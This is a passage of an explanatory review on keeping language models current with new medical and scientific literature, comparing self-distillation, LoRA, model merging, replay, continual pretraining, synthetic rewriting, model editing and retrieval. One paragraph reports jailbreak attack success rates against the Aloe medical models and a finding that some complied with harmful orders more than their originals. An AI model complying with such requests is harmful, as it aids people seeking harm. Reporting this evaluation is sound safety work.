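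How quickly the teacher followed the student affected results on every task. Accuracy on the new task rose as the teacher followed more quickly, then fell. At the fastest rate, Qwen ended at or below its untrained accuracy on every task. The best rate depended on the task and the model, so a team has to search for it.

Zuin and colleagues also included tasks that contradict what the model had already learned, such as arithmetic in base nine. On these tasks, training on text generated by the teacher beat training on text generated by the student by a median of 8 points, with almost no difference in general ability. A student that generates its own text tends to repeat its old behaviour, so it seldom reaches the point where the new rule would apply. A clinical guideline that reverses an earlier recommendation could pose the same problem, though the experiments included no medical example.

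In October, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) reported a more serious weakness of SDFT in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion weights on news from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Before training, the models could answer at most 1.5 per cent of questions about this news. They could answer 35.5 to 48.3 per cent after SFT, but only 5.8 to 10.3 per cent after SDFT. A student that knows nothing about an event writes wrong answers, which the teacher then has to correct. Models trained with SDFT kept more general ability than those trained with SFT, but they had learned so little that there was little to cause forgetting.

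This contradicts the 89 per cent that Shenfeld and colleagues reported for new facts. The teacher's prompt may explain much of the difference. In Shenfeld and colleagues' natural-disaster experiment, the teacher saw both the article and the answer, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave theirs the reference answer. When Shenfeld and colleagues showed the teacher only the article, accuracy was 75 per cent, and it was lower still when the teacher saw only the answer. Shenfeld and colleagues also tuned the settings for each method, while Zhu and colleagues used the same settings for all of them, which may have favoured the methods those settings suited.

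Zhu and colleagues propose a faster variant, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD). The teacher is again given the correct answer, but it scores that answer instead of text written by the student, so the student doesn't have to generate any. Where several words would fit, such as "weight" and "mass", the teacher's probabilities still leave some chance for the alternatives. At such points in the tool-use data, SFT raised the average probability of the word in the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.94, while GCD raised it to 0.86.

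Models trained with GCD learned the news about as well as those trained with SFT, scoring 38.0 to 45.8 per cent. In two of the three models, GCD preserved general ability better than SFT by only 0.5 and 1.4 points, so it prevented little of the forgetting. SFT lowered all three models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 16 to 22 points, and GCD lowered them by almost as much. This fits the earlier evidence that teaching a model facts it does not know makes its other answers less reliable.

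Zhu and colleagues added a plain KL penalty that kept the student close to the original model's predictions on the new answers themselves. A weak penalty gave results similar to SFT, and a stronger one reduced how much of the news the model learned.

### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA freezes the original weights, so it seems a natural way to protect old abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. Newer results support the first finding more often than the second.

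*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training BERT on a sequence of language tasks caused 19.9 points of forgetting when all its weights were trained, but only 0.6 points with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The fully trained model still ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5 per cent against 59.5, so the LoRA model must have learned much less to begin with.

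A fair test would compare full fine-tuning and LoRA when both have learned the same amount. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 1.5B on four question sets. On MedQA medical exam questions, full fine-tuning gained 191 correct answers and lost 264, while LoRA gained 193 and lost 286. On the other three sets, the two methods gained equal numbers of correct answers and lost similar numbers. At least in this small model, LoRA no longer protected old abilities better than full fine-tuning once it had learned as much.

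In the closest test to a real medical update, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and lost more of the model's old abilities. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) used continued pretraining to teach the instruction-following Qwen2.5 14B Brazil's official clinical guidelines. Four other models produced the training text, about 70 million tokens, by rewriting 178 guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles and question-and-answer pairs. Accuracy on open questions about guidelines rose from 27.9 per cent to 86.3 with full fine-tuning and 77.1 with LoRA. The average on five other tests, most of them medical, fell by 4.7 points with full fine-tuning and 7.7 with LoRA. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 79.7 to 69.3 with full fine-tuning and 65.6 with LoRA.

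The mathematics of LoRA allows this result. The trained model computes (W + BA)x, so training doesn't change the output for an input x where Ax = 0. With a rank of 16 and inputs of 4,096 numbers, training can affect only 16 directions of the input. But the change along those directions can be arbitrarily large, and inputs from old text can also have components along them. Abonizio and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shuttleworth and colleagues, which found that LoRA creates strong new directions unrelated to the original weights and that these harm other tasks. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that such directions overlap with the ones needed to follow instructions, but they did not measure this.

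*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (October 2026) compares LoRA with other ways of training a small number of weights. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, but a related method, DoRA, scored higher on the new tasks in 10 of 14 comparisons. In one of the three settings where LoRA did not have the lowest average forgetting, a run at a high learning rate gave it the highest. In MedCL-Bench, O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks apart, still lost 34 points on earlier datasets.

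These results are compatible if LoRA mainly limits how much a model learns. A small update would then cause little forgetting, as in the BERT experiment. A large update confined to a few directions could still cause more forgetting than one spread over all the weights. LoRA remains useful because it uses little memory and its update is easy to remove.

### Merging a specialised model with its original

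Interpolation, the simplest form of model merging, takes a weighted average of the specialised model's parameters and the original's. It needs no further training, and the merged model runs as fast as either one. The remaining work is to choose the proportions by testing several mixtures on both the new subject and the old abilities.

The two-weight model shows why this can work. Its original weights are (1, 1), and training on the new case alone moves them to (3, 1). At a fraction t of the way between them, the loss on the new case is 2(1 − t)² and the loss on the old one is 2t². Moving a quarter of the way brings 44 per cent of the improvement on the new case and only 6 per cent of the damage to the old one, while moving halfway brings 75 and 25 per cent. This happens because the original weights minimise the old loss, so a small move barely raises it, while the new loss falls steeply from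 the same point.

The argument depends on the loss changing smoothly between the two models. If training has changed the weights a lot, the averaged model may be good at neither task. This probably explains why Harmon and colleagues' merges failed.

Merging can also combine several specialised versions of one model. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2026) describes three training stages, with merging between SFT and safety training. The merge is meant to make the model depend less on any single training run. Because safety training comes last, the merge cannot dilute it.

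### Mixing general data into medical training

Developers of medical models rarely have the base model's original training data to replay, so they mix in general data from elsewhere. The Aloe models, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, are built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 and range from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Of their 2 million supervised fine-tuning examples, 400,000 are not medical. About two thirds of these teach instruction-following, 17.5 per cent teach the model to call software functions, and 15 per cent involve long documents.

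On average over four sets of medical exam questions, the Qwen-based Aloe models beat the general instruction-following versions of Qwen by 3.4 points at 7B and 2.2 at 72B. The Llama-based Aloe models gained less than a point. Forty-nine doctors who compared answers to health questions from Reddit had no significant preference between any two models. The training lowered some scores. Relation extraction fell from 54.3 to 44.9 per cent in the 7B Qwen version, though the larger Qwen version improved on the same test. These are medical tests of finished models, so they cannot isolate the effect of the general data or show whether general knowledge survived. The Aloe models also started from versions that had not yet learned to act as assistants, so the general examples taught new behaviour as well as preserving old skills.

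Abonizio and colleagues tested general data by mixing English web text into the guideline training in equal parts. In a smaller experiment, with text from one rewriting model, the average on the five other tests was 67.4 per cent with the web text and 66.9 without it, compared with 68.8 before training. But accuracy on true-or-false questions about the guidelines fell from 69.6 to 63.8 per cent when web text was added. With text from all four rewriting models, adding web text made almost no difference to the average on the other tests (64.3 against 64.1), and open-question accuracy dropped from 86.3 to 80.0 per cent. Web text gives a model no practice in following instructions, the ability that had suffered most, and it was in a different language from the Brazilian tests.

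Replaying a variety of old tasks can also protect abilities that were not rehearsed. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to label the stance of Chinese texts and measured its accuracy on four unrelated tests that no method had rehearsed. Average accuracy fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 points with replay of one old task. It rose by 1.1 points when the model rehearsed four different tasks, using questions and answers it had written itself, and the gain on the new task was about the same.

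That protection barely reduced new learning because the replay examples were added to the new data. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues kept the total at 256 examples and replaced 59 medical questions with replay examples. The worst loss on any unrelated test shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain on medical questions fell from 1.2 to 0.5 points. A team with a fixed number of training examples therefore gives up some new learning for each old example it adds.

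General examples are also a weak way to preserve refusals, and Aloe's developers train for these in a separate final stage. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, on 276,000 examples that include attempts to trick it into harmful replies. On a test of such attacks, the success rate fell from 15 per cent for the general Llama model to 7 for the 70B Aloe model, and from 14 to 8 for the 72B Qwen version. For the 8B Aloe model, it rose from 17 to 22 per cent. Nakao and Takemoto gave models harmful orders without any tricks and found Aloe models less safe than their originals, so resistance to these attacks does not guarantee refusal in other settings.

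### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on how people will use the model. For a fixed set of labelling tasks, such as coding diagnoses or extracting drug interactions, separate adapters are the best-supported option. They cause no forgetting, require training few weights and allow new tasks to be added in any order. *Beyond Static Models* rates such designs as needing little compute to train, with a small delay when the model runs and storage that grows with the number of tasks. The same approach can work for an assistant if a LoRA addition stays detachable and a program sends only medical questions to the specialised version.

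A single assistant that has to do everything needs a different approach, which depends on the training data. For thousands of worked answers on subjects the model partly knows, self-distillation is worth trying if the model has at least 7 billion weights and the team can accept about four times the training time. For facts that are truly new to the model, SFT or GCD learns more, and adding varied general instructions answered by the original model can limit the damage to old abilities. For a large body of raw text, the team can train at a low learning rate and then merge the result with the original model in several proportions. If the merged models lose too much new knowledge or too much of their old ability, the next thing to try is a KL penalty on old or self-generated text. EWC has little advantage over a plain penalty on weight change.

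Storage and privacy limits can determine which method to use. A hospital that isn't allowed to keep old patient records can't replay them, but it can usually keep the old model and use it to generate replacement examples. A model trained on patient records might repeat parts of them, so the hospital would need to check the generated text as well. If the old datasets are available and small, joint training from the original model is simpler than any continual method and gave the best result in MedCL-Bench.

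The team should run each candidate method at several learning rates and plot accuracy on the new task against the share of old answers that stay correct. At a single learning rate, a method can seem to preserve old abilities because it learned little, as LoRA did on BERT and SDFT did on the news questions. The pilot should use the exact model the team plans to release, since GEM was one of the best methods on T5-base but one of the worst on a small Qwen model.

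## How can a model be trained on new literature year after year?

PubMed gains about 1.5 million records in the year after a model's knowledge cutoff. Developers could continue training the same model on each new batch of text, a proposal known as lifelong or continual pretraining. This would cost far less than pretraining a new model each time, but a loss of old abilities that hardly matters after one update could build up over ten.

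### Papers by field and by year

In an early test, *Lifelong Pretraining*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) continued training RoBERTa, the small model that Gururangan and colleagues had used, on research papers from biomedicine, then computer science, materials science and physics. They then fine-tuned copies of the final model on labelled tasks from each field. The three later rounds of training could overwrite what the model had learned from the biomedical papers.

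The model lost most of what it had gained from the biomedical papers as it trained on other fields. On ChemProt, the chemical and protein task from the earlier RoBERTa experiment, it scored 82.0 without further training and 83.7 after training on biomedical papers alone. After training on all four fields it scored 82.1, losing almost all of the gain. On a second biomedical task, it kept about half of its gain. Its loss on biomedical text fell from 1.99 to 1.21 after the biomedical papers, then rose to 1.65 by the end.

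The best remedy was distillation, which penalizes the model when its predictions differ from those of the copy saved after the previous field. The penalty is much like Marek and colleagues'. With distillation, the final model scored 83.4 on ChemProt, close to the model trained only on biomedicine, but training took about 1.7 times as long. Replaying 100,000 stored examples from earlier fields helped less (82.7). Distillation also made the model slightly worse on the physics tasks, the last field in the sequence, probably because the penalty limits new learning as well as forgetting.

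Text changes much less from one year to the next than it does between biomedicine and physics. Jin and colleagues also tested change over time, using tweets from 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020. At predicting the hashtags of 2020 tweets, the original RoBERTa scored 56.4, a version trained on 2014 tweets scored 59.6, and a version trained on 2020 tweets scored 59.9. Most of the gain came from learning how people write tweets, and training on tweets six years newer added only 0.3 points. Hashtag prediction tests few facts, though, so a model could do well on it without having learned anything about 2020.

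Dong, Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series*, applied the yearly schedule to scientific papers. They trained a RoBERTa-type model from scratch on papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to 2008, about 1.2 billion words. They then trained it for one pass on the papers from 2009, saved a copy, and did the same for each year up to 2020. For comparison, they trained another model for one pass on all the papers in random order.

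The yearly model was at least as good on most tasks. It scored 92.1 against the shuffled model's 84.0 at identifying papers that span several fields, and predicted which papers cite each other with 95.5 per cent accuracy against 93.3. The shuffled model did better on some tasks, such as classifying the purpose of a citation (81.8 against 79.9). However, the yearly model had an advantage because it was trained twice on the papers up to 2008, while the shuffled model was trained on everything once. Dong and colleagues also found that forgetting depended heavily on the task. Of two rather similar tasks, one showed forgetting and the other showed the opposite.

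Their model's vocabulary is a weakness for anyone who wants to keep training it on literature published after 2020. It consists of about 53,000 whole words chosen from abstracts up to 2020, so it has no token for a word that scientists coined later. Models that use word fragments can at least spell a new gene or drug name, even if the pieces mean nothing by themselves.

### Six models and a year of new web pages

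*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest recent test of a time-based update. The researchers used six open models from the OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion weights each. They trained each model further on only web pages collected after its knowledge cutoff, mostly from March 2024 to June 2025. The pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection that a scoring program has filtered for educational value. They made a strictly filtered set of 6 billion tokens and a looser one of 40 billion.

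The team tested knowledge of events with Daily Oracle, a set of true-or-false and four-option questions generated from daily news. The score is an F1 from 0 to 1, averaged over the possible answers so that a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common one. Five of the six models improved on questions about events after their cutoff, and the average gain across all six was 0.043. Five also improved on questions about earlier events. On thirteen general tests of everyday inference, school science and broad knowledge, every model's average stayed within 0.01 of the original.

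The average stayed steady, but scores on some tests changed. In OLMo 2 1B, accuracy rose from 62 to 72 per cent on a yes-or-no reading test and fell from 57 to 50 per cent on a test of common sense. OLMo 2 7B, the model that gained most on news, lost 6 points on the same common-sense test.

The team also counted individual answers, as Harmon and colleagues had done. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, OLMo 2 7B changed from wrong to right on 26.0 per cent of all questions and from right to wrong on 9.3 per cent. That implies a gain of 16.7 points, but the paper's accuracy table shows a rise from 62 to 69 per cent for the same model and questions, so at least one of these results must be wrong. With only two options, many answers can also change by luck. At accuracies of 62 and 69 per cent, Harmon and colleagues' correction predicts that 0.38 × 0.31, or 11.8 per cent,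 of answers would go from right to wrong by chance. The 9.3 per cent therefore doesn't prove that the model lost any facts, and some of the 26.0 per cent must be luck as well.

Across 191 combinations of model, learning rate and training set, gains and losses rose together. The line that fits them best is

share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

The line predicts that a model gaining 10 per cent of the answers would lose 8.5 per cent. It predicts a net loss when the gain is below about 6 per cent, so a small update may be worse than none. In practice, 82 per cent of the combinations had a net gain.

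### What the news questions measured

Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their newest training text, about events the models could not have seen in training. Much of the improvement on recent events appeared on these questions too, so the gains may not all be new knowledge. The table shows these results beside the others. Its second column gives the number of tokens each model was trained on in its original pretraining, per weight.

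| Model | Tokens per weight | Change on events before the cutoff | Change on events after the cutoff | Change on events after the new text ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 555 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.059 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.007 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.028 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.049 |
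| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.023 |

The average gain on events after the new text ended was 0.028, about two thirds of the gain on events that the text could have covered. The team fairly concludes that the models did not simply memorise pages, but the result also means that most of the gain may have little to do with learning particular events. A model may have learned the general situation in 2025, which helps it guess what happened next, or become better at answering this type of question. Training another copy on the same amount of older educational text would separate these explanations, but the study does not include that comparison.

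A sequential experiment in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. The team trained Llama 3.2 3B on the new text in three half-year batches, in order. Training on the first half of 2024 alone raised the model's score on questions about the first half of 2025 from 0.507 to 0.566. Training on the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025 then raised it to 0.589. So nearly three quarters of the gain came before the model had read anything from the first half of 2025.

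After three rounds of updates, the model in the same experiment scored 0.535 on events before the cutoff, compared with 0.536 originally, and performed almost as well as a copy trained on all three half-years at once. This is encouraging, but a biomedical model updated every year would go through ten rounds in a decade.

In the table, OLMo 2 7B, which had the fewest pretraining tokens per weight, made the largest gain, while Llama 3.2 1B, which had the most, did not gain on events after its cutoff. This is consistent with Marek and colleagues' finding that heavily pretrained small models have little spare capacity. But Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the pattern, and with only six models the correlation could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16).

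### The recipe, and whether it suits science

Öncel and colleagues recommend a small set of good text over a large set of mediocre text. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B, the 40-billion-token set gave the same scores as the 6-billion-token one, and only OLMo 2 1B did slightly better with more (0.51 against 0.49). Seven passes over the smaller set did not noticeably help Gemma either. Scores levelled off within the first third of training, so they advise short runs at regular intervals. If memory is limited, LoRA with a rank of at least 128 does nearly as well as full training and saves memory, though not time. For Llama 3.2 3B, the score on recent events rose from 0.484 to 0.540 with full training and to 0.534 with LoRA at rank 256.

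They also advise running continued pretraining (CPT) before supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After the same instruction tuning, OLMo 2 7B averaged 53 per cent on the news questions if it had first been trained on the new pages and 48 per cent if it had not.

Their suggested learning rate, about 0.00003, needs more caution because it comes from Gemma 3 1B, the only model for which the team tried as many as nine rates. OLMo 2 1B ended slightly below its original score on the news questions at nearly that rate, but improved clearly at 0.000001. OLMo 2 7B also made its large gains at 0.000001. The team recommends tuning the rate on held-out questions, which is safer than relying on the suggested value.

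A year of new PubMed records differs from the web crawls in two further ways. The crawls revisit old sites, so only 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses in each were new. The rest had appeared in earlier crawls, though their content may have changed. Training on a new crawl therefore works as replay, which the researchers give as the main reason the models kept their old knowledge. New PubMed records don't overlap with old ones in this way, because each describes a different paper. New papers restate older findings in their introductions, but they contain no news, recipes or computer code. A biomedical team could restore the overlap by mixing in older papers and general text. The older papers are easy to get because the library reissues the complete PubMed database every year, and one year's new records make up only about 4 per cent of it.

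The other difference is the test, Daily Oracle, which asks about business, politics, the arts and similar news in a format where guessing gets a quarter or half of the answers right. Many outlets often cover the same news event, so a crawl may describe it dozens of times in different words, whereas a new result about a kinase may appear in one paper. The study shows that regular updates can be safe for small general models, but it gives little evidence about whether they teach a model new science.

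### Ten years of protein databases

Protein databases offer a direct biological test of yearly training, because they are released at regular intervals and biologists correct them as they grow. For *CoPeP*, Patil, Malviya and colleagues (2026) used one release a year from 2015 to 2024 of UniRef100, a version of the UniProt protein database that merges identical sequences. The database grew from 69 million sequences to 430 million over that period. Together the ten releases contain 580 million different entries, so about 150 million had disappeared by 2024. UniProt removes entries that turn out to be redundant or to be pseudogenes, which are stretches of DNA that resemble genes but do not produce a working protein.

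The team trained AMPLIFY, a protein model with 120 million weights, on each release in turn for 100,000 steps. AMPLIFY fills in hidden amino acids, much as RoBERTa fills in hidden words. Each year, the team held the learning rate constant for most of the training, then lowered it to zero over the last 10,000 steps to produce the version for testing. They started the next year's training from the copy saved before the rate fell. Anyone planning yearly updates could likewise keep one copy for further training and another for use. Rofin and colleagues' results suggest that continuing from the copy saved before the rate falls also protects against forgetting, since lowering the rate seems to make a model more fragile.

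Plain sequential training did nothing else. The team compared it with five methods, and two kinds of them use the history of the database.

Replay mixed old entries into each year's training and favoured those that had lasted. If c(x) is the number of earlier releases that contain entry x, the probability of drawing it is

P(x) = c(x) / (sum of c over all old entries)

An entry that appeared in six earlier releases is six times as likely to be replayed as one that appeared once, because a sequence that has survived years of checking is probably a real protein. However, a reliable protein added last year gets little weight because it has had no time to persist, and an entry that biologists removed after six years can still be replayed. The training loss was (1 − λ) times the loss on new entries plus λ times the loss on replayed ones, and λ was set to 0.36 by a search.

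Unlearning works in the other direction and pushes the model away from entries that were in last year's release but not in this one. In gradient ascent, the loss becomes

loss on this year's entries − λ × loss on removed entries

so training lowers the first term and raises the second. The weight λ was only 0.015, because maximising a loss has no natural stopping point and can wreck a model. In a gentler version, called random labels, the model trains to predict random amino acids for the removed sequences.

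The remaining two methods are meant to keep the model able to learn. Shrink and Perturb scales down all the weights at the start of each year and adds random noise. Hare and Tortoise keeps a slowly moving average of the weights and regularly resets the model to it.

The table gives the perplexity on 10,000 well-studied proteins, where lower is better. The margin of error on most figures is about 0.04.

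| Training | Perplexity after the 2024 release |
|---|---|
| Replay favouring persistent entries | 6.16 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 6.33 |
| The 2015 release alone, trained as long as the sequence | 6.34 |
| Random labels | 6.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.36 |
| Hare and Tortoise | 6.38 |
| The 2024 release alone, trained as long as the sequence | 6.39 |
| Plain sequential training | 6.47 |
| All ten releases together | 6.57 |
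| The 2024 release alone, 100,000 steps | 7.48 |

Here, training on all the data at once did worse than every sequential method, although it usually sets the upper limit for continual methods. Patil and colleagues suggest this was because the pooled data contained the millions of entries that biologists had since removed. In a smaller experiment that supports this explanation, a model trained only on entries present in both the 2022 and 2024 releases had a perplexity 2.5 per cent lower than one trained on the whole 2024 release, despite having 64 per cent as many sequences.

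The 2015 row casts doubt on the benchmark as a measure of keeping up. The paper reports that long training on the 2015 release alone matched sequential training, and its figures show it doing slightly better (6.34 against 6.47). Nine years of new sequences therefore brought plain training no benefit on this test. This is probably because the test uses proteins that laboratories have confirmed, many of them human or mouse, and biologists sequenced most such proteins early. This choice of proteins also favours replay, which draws most often on old entries that have lasted.

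On ProteinGym, which asks a model to rank mutations by how well the altered protein works, the methods ranked differently. Gradient ascent and Hare and Tortoise did best, and replay did much worse. Shrink and Perturb won most often on a set of tests of protein function and structure, and random labels won most often on a set that covers less studied organisms. Gradient ascent got noticeably worse on these last two sets after 2022, when UniProt removed an unusually large number of entries. Unlearning treats every removed entry as a mistake, but a redundant sequence can be a valid protein that the database lists elsewhere, and pushing the model away from it would teach something false.

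Much of this does not carry over to papers. PubMed marks withdrawn papers but keeps abstracts whether or not later work supports them, so an abstract's persistence there is not evidence that its findings are true. A comparable signal might be how often later reviews and guidelines repeat a finding. The warning about tests does carry over, because a model tested only on well-established biology can seem up to date without having learned anything new.

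### Why one reading teaches few facts

Suppose a new paper reports that drug X blocks enzyme Y. During CPT, this sentence appears once, in a batch with text from many other papers, and the loss is averaged over every token in the batch. In a batch of a million tokens, the one token that names the enzyme contributes a millionth of the loss. The fact therefore changes the weights much less than wording that many papers share, which pushes them in the same direction many times. This agrees with the Fraunhofer team's finding that German medical models learned style before facts.

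Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, measured how many training steps a model needs to learn a fact when no other text shares the update. They trained models with 110 million weights on made-up biographies, then taught them one new fact at a time by repeating a single sentence, such as one naming a person's employer. With LoRA, it typically took 37 to 59 steps before the model ranked the new answer above its previous best guess. Training all the weights took 2 to 11 steps, depending on the learning rate and the model, so one reading was not enough even in this ideal case.

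Training on a single sentence also teaches a model the fact in only one direction. Next-token training on "X blocks Y" raises the probability of Y after "X blocks", but it doesn't directly train the model to answer "Which drug blocks Y?" with X, even though a person who read the sentence could do so immediately.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia articles on recent disasters, continued pretraining on the articles taught the model only a small fraction of what it learned from supervised fine-tuning on questions about them.

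### Rewriting papers for training

Developers can close part of this gap by using a language model to rewrite each document many times before training. The sentence about the drug becomes paraphrases, a short encyclopaedia entry, a comparison with other drugs that block Y, and questions that ask for X as well as for Y. The training data then contains the fact in many contexts and in both directions. A model trained repeatedly on only the original text can lower the loss by memorising the exact wording, without connecting the fact to anything else.

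Yang, Band and colleagues named the approach in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2025). Their system, EntiGraph, lists the people, things and ideas in a document and has a language model write about how pairs of them are related. A document with 20 items has 190 pairs, so even a short text can yield a large and varied training set.

The best medical test so far is the Brazilian study by Abonizio and colleagues. After training on rewritten clinical guidelines, their model could answer most questions about them, but it became somewhat worse at following instructions. The method also took almost 400,000 tokens per guideline. At that rate, the records that PubMed added in 2023 would become about 600 billion tokens, close to a third of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 2. Abstracts are much shorter than guidelines and would need fewer tokens, but treating every paper this way would still be too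 expensive for a team.

Rewriting every new paper many times for training is probably a bad idea, because many new findings are preliminary and some are wrong. Rewriting a finding a hundred times removes the signs of its uncertainty, unless the rewriting model keeps phrases such as "in a small trial". That model can also add mistakes, which then appear in many versions. It therefore makes sense to rewrite guidelines, systematic reviews and curated database entries, and to train on the original text of ordinary papers for the field's vocabulary and background.

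Teaching many new facts can also damage what a model already knows, especially where names are alike, as they often are in biology.

### Replacing a fact that has changed

New literature also contradicts old literature, as when a guideline changes the recommended first treatment for a disease or a gene gets a new name. Training on the new answer replaces the old one because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's raw score is p − 1 for the right answer and p for each of the others, where p is that answer's probability. A training step therefore raises the right answer's score and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability.

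Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.90 to the old treatment, 0.05 to the new one and 0.05 to a third. If one step could move the scores directly by the size of these slopes, the new treatment would rise to 0.24 and the old one would fall to 0.67. A second step would raise the new treatment to 0.55 and lower the old one to 0.37, making the new treatment the most likely answer. In a real network the scores depend on shared weights, so the change is slower and also affects other answers.

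When the standard treatment changes, replaying older papers pushes the model back towards the old answer, because many of them describe the old treatment as standard. A penalty that keeps predictions close to the original model's has the same effect. Methods that protect old knowledge also protect the parts that are out of date.

Dates can keep old and new facts from contradicting each other, because "In 2012 the first treatment was A" and "In 2024 it was B" are both true. In work published in October 2026, Zhao and Zhu studied how a model learns such histories. They invented 25,000 people, each with records from 2000 to 2024 in which details such as the employer changed over the years. They trained some models on each person's records in date order and others on the same records shuffled.

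The models that read the records in order became what the paper calls specialists, which recalled the latest records well but soon forgot earlier years. The shuffled models became generalists, which answered questions about any year. They differ because learning to use the year helps prediction very little unless the records are shuffled. When records come in order, a person's details are almost always the same as in the previous record, so knowing the year reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer by at most 0.01 bits. When records are shuffled, an employer from 2004 may follow one from 2021, and knowing the year reduces that uncertainty by 0.69 bits.

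The specialists were also easier to update. In the smallest models, trained on records without dates, a changed fact took 51 steps to overwrite in the specialist and 88 in the generalist. In models with 682 million weights the figures were 49 and 118. The researchers explain the difference with the formula

steps needed = D / (η × A × G)

D is the gap between the log probabilities of the old and new answers. In the treatment example it is log (0.90/0.05), or 2.9. η is the learning rate, G is the total size of the slopes at the start, and A is a constant the researchers fitted once. The specialists' gap was about as large as the generalists', but the specialists' slopes were much steeper, so each step moved them further. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured number of steps.

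Most scientists need a model that remembers the past, so Zhao and Zhu combined chronological and shuffled training. They took Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-following Google model, and 5,324 real facts that had changed between 2001 and 2023, such as the head coach of a football club. The model trained on the answers for 2016 to 2023 in date order, without the year in the question, and on the whole history shuffled, with the year. Ordinary web text made up the rest of the 140 million tokens.

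Accuracy rose from 42 to 98 per cent on the latest answers and from 40 to 99 per cent on past years. Scores on general tests fell by at most about one point. Overwriting a fact afterwards took fewer steps than in the original Gemma, and about half as many as in a version trained on the same records in shuffled order. The order of the records seems to matter a great deal for getting the latest answer right. In a parallel experiment with the invented people, the version trained with recent records in order gave the latest answer 93 per cent of the time, while the shuffled version did so 22 per cent of the time.

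The model reached 98 per cent after practising the same facts that the test asked about, in the form of questions, with about 16,000 tokens of practice per fact. This shows that a model can hold a current answer and its history together if someone has already extracted both, but not that it could work out from a set of papers that a recommendation had changed. None of the facts were scientific, and scientific papers are messier than these records. It is clear who coaches a team at a given time, but two trials published in the same month may disagree.

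The protection was also narrow. On facts of the same kind that were left out of the training, the trained model lost about a quarter of the past-year answers that the original Gemma had got right. It did not get worse on unrelated facts from another test. In medicine, the facts most at risk would be those closest to the updated ones, such as treatments for related diseases, so a replay set should cover them as well.

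The researchers found the same pattern with software, where a tool's web address or required inputs change from one version to the next. A model trained on recent versions in order gave the current details 98 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for one trained on them in shuffled order. Both could still answer questions about older versions if the question named the version. Clinical guidelines, which come out in dated editions, may be medicine's closest equivalent to these versioned records.

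For a handful of corrections, a developer can skip training and use model editing, which calculates a change to a few weight matrices in order to change one fact. Zhao and Zhu used each of four editing methods to make 60 edits to models trained on the invented people. In the model trained on its recent records in order, the edits changed only 0.8 to 2.1 per cent of other people's facts, but they changed more of the edited person's earlier records. Three of the methods changed about 15 per cent of those records, and the fourth, ROME, changed 82 per cent. If a treatment recommendation is edited this way, a researcher who asks what patients received in a 2012 trial may get the 2024 answer.

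## When is it better to look papers up than to train on them?

A language model can use a paper it was never trained on if a search program finds the relevant passage and adds it to the prompt. This method, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), suits facts that are new, appear in only a few papers or may later change. Training is better for teaching the vocabulary and background the model needs to understand the retrieved passages.

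### From a question to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts each paper into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, which the program stores in an index. When a question comes in, the same model turns it into a list, and the program compares that list with the stored ones, often by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but if they had only two, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 against one at (1, 0), so the first passage would rank higher. Some systems have another model reread the best candidates and reorder them. The program then copies the top passages into the prompt with their sources, and the language model writes an answer that cites them.

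When a model looks up papers and cites them, a reader can open them and check the answer. A model that answers from its weights cannot reliably identify which document a fact came from.

The search can miss papers, for instance because they use an older name for a gene. If it finds each relevant paper 80 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, a model that needs four papers gets all of them only 41 per cent of the time. The search also matches passages by their similarity to the question, regardless of their quality. A small early trial and a large later one that contradicts it may match equally well, and the passages may not mention how many patients each trial had.

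Prompt length is also limited. A prompt of one million tokens holds about 360 papers at the average length in Gururangan and colleagues' corpus. Some questions, such as why one class of drugs keeps failing in trials, need a whole field's background, and there may be no passage that states the answer. According to *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* (2026), a model given the right passages can still write a summary that reflects its training data instead, or credit a finding to the wrong source.

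### ScienceMeter

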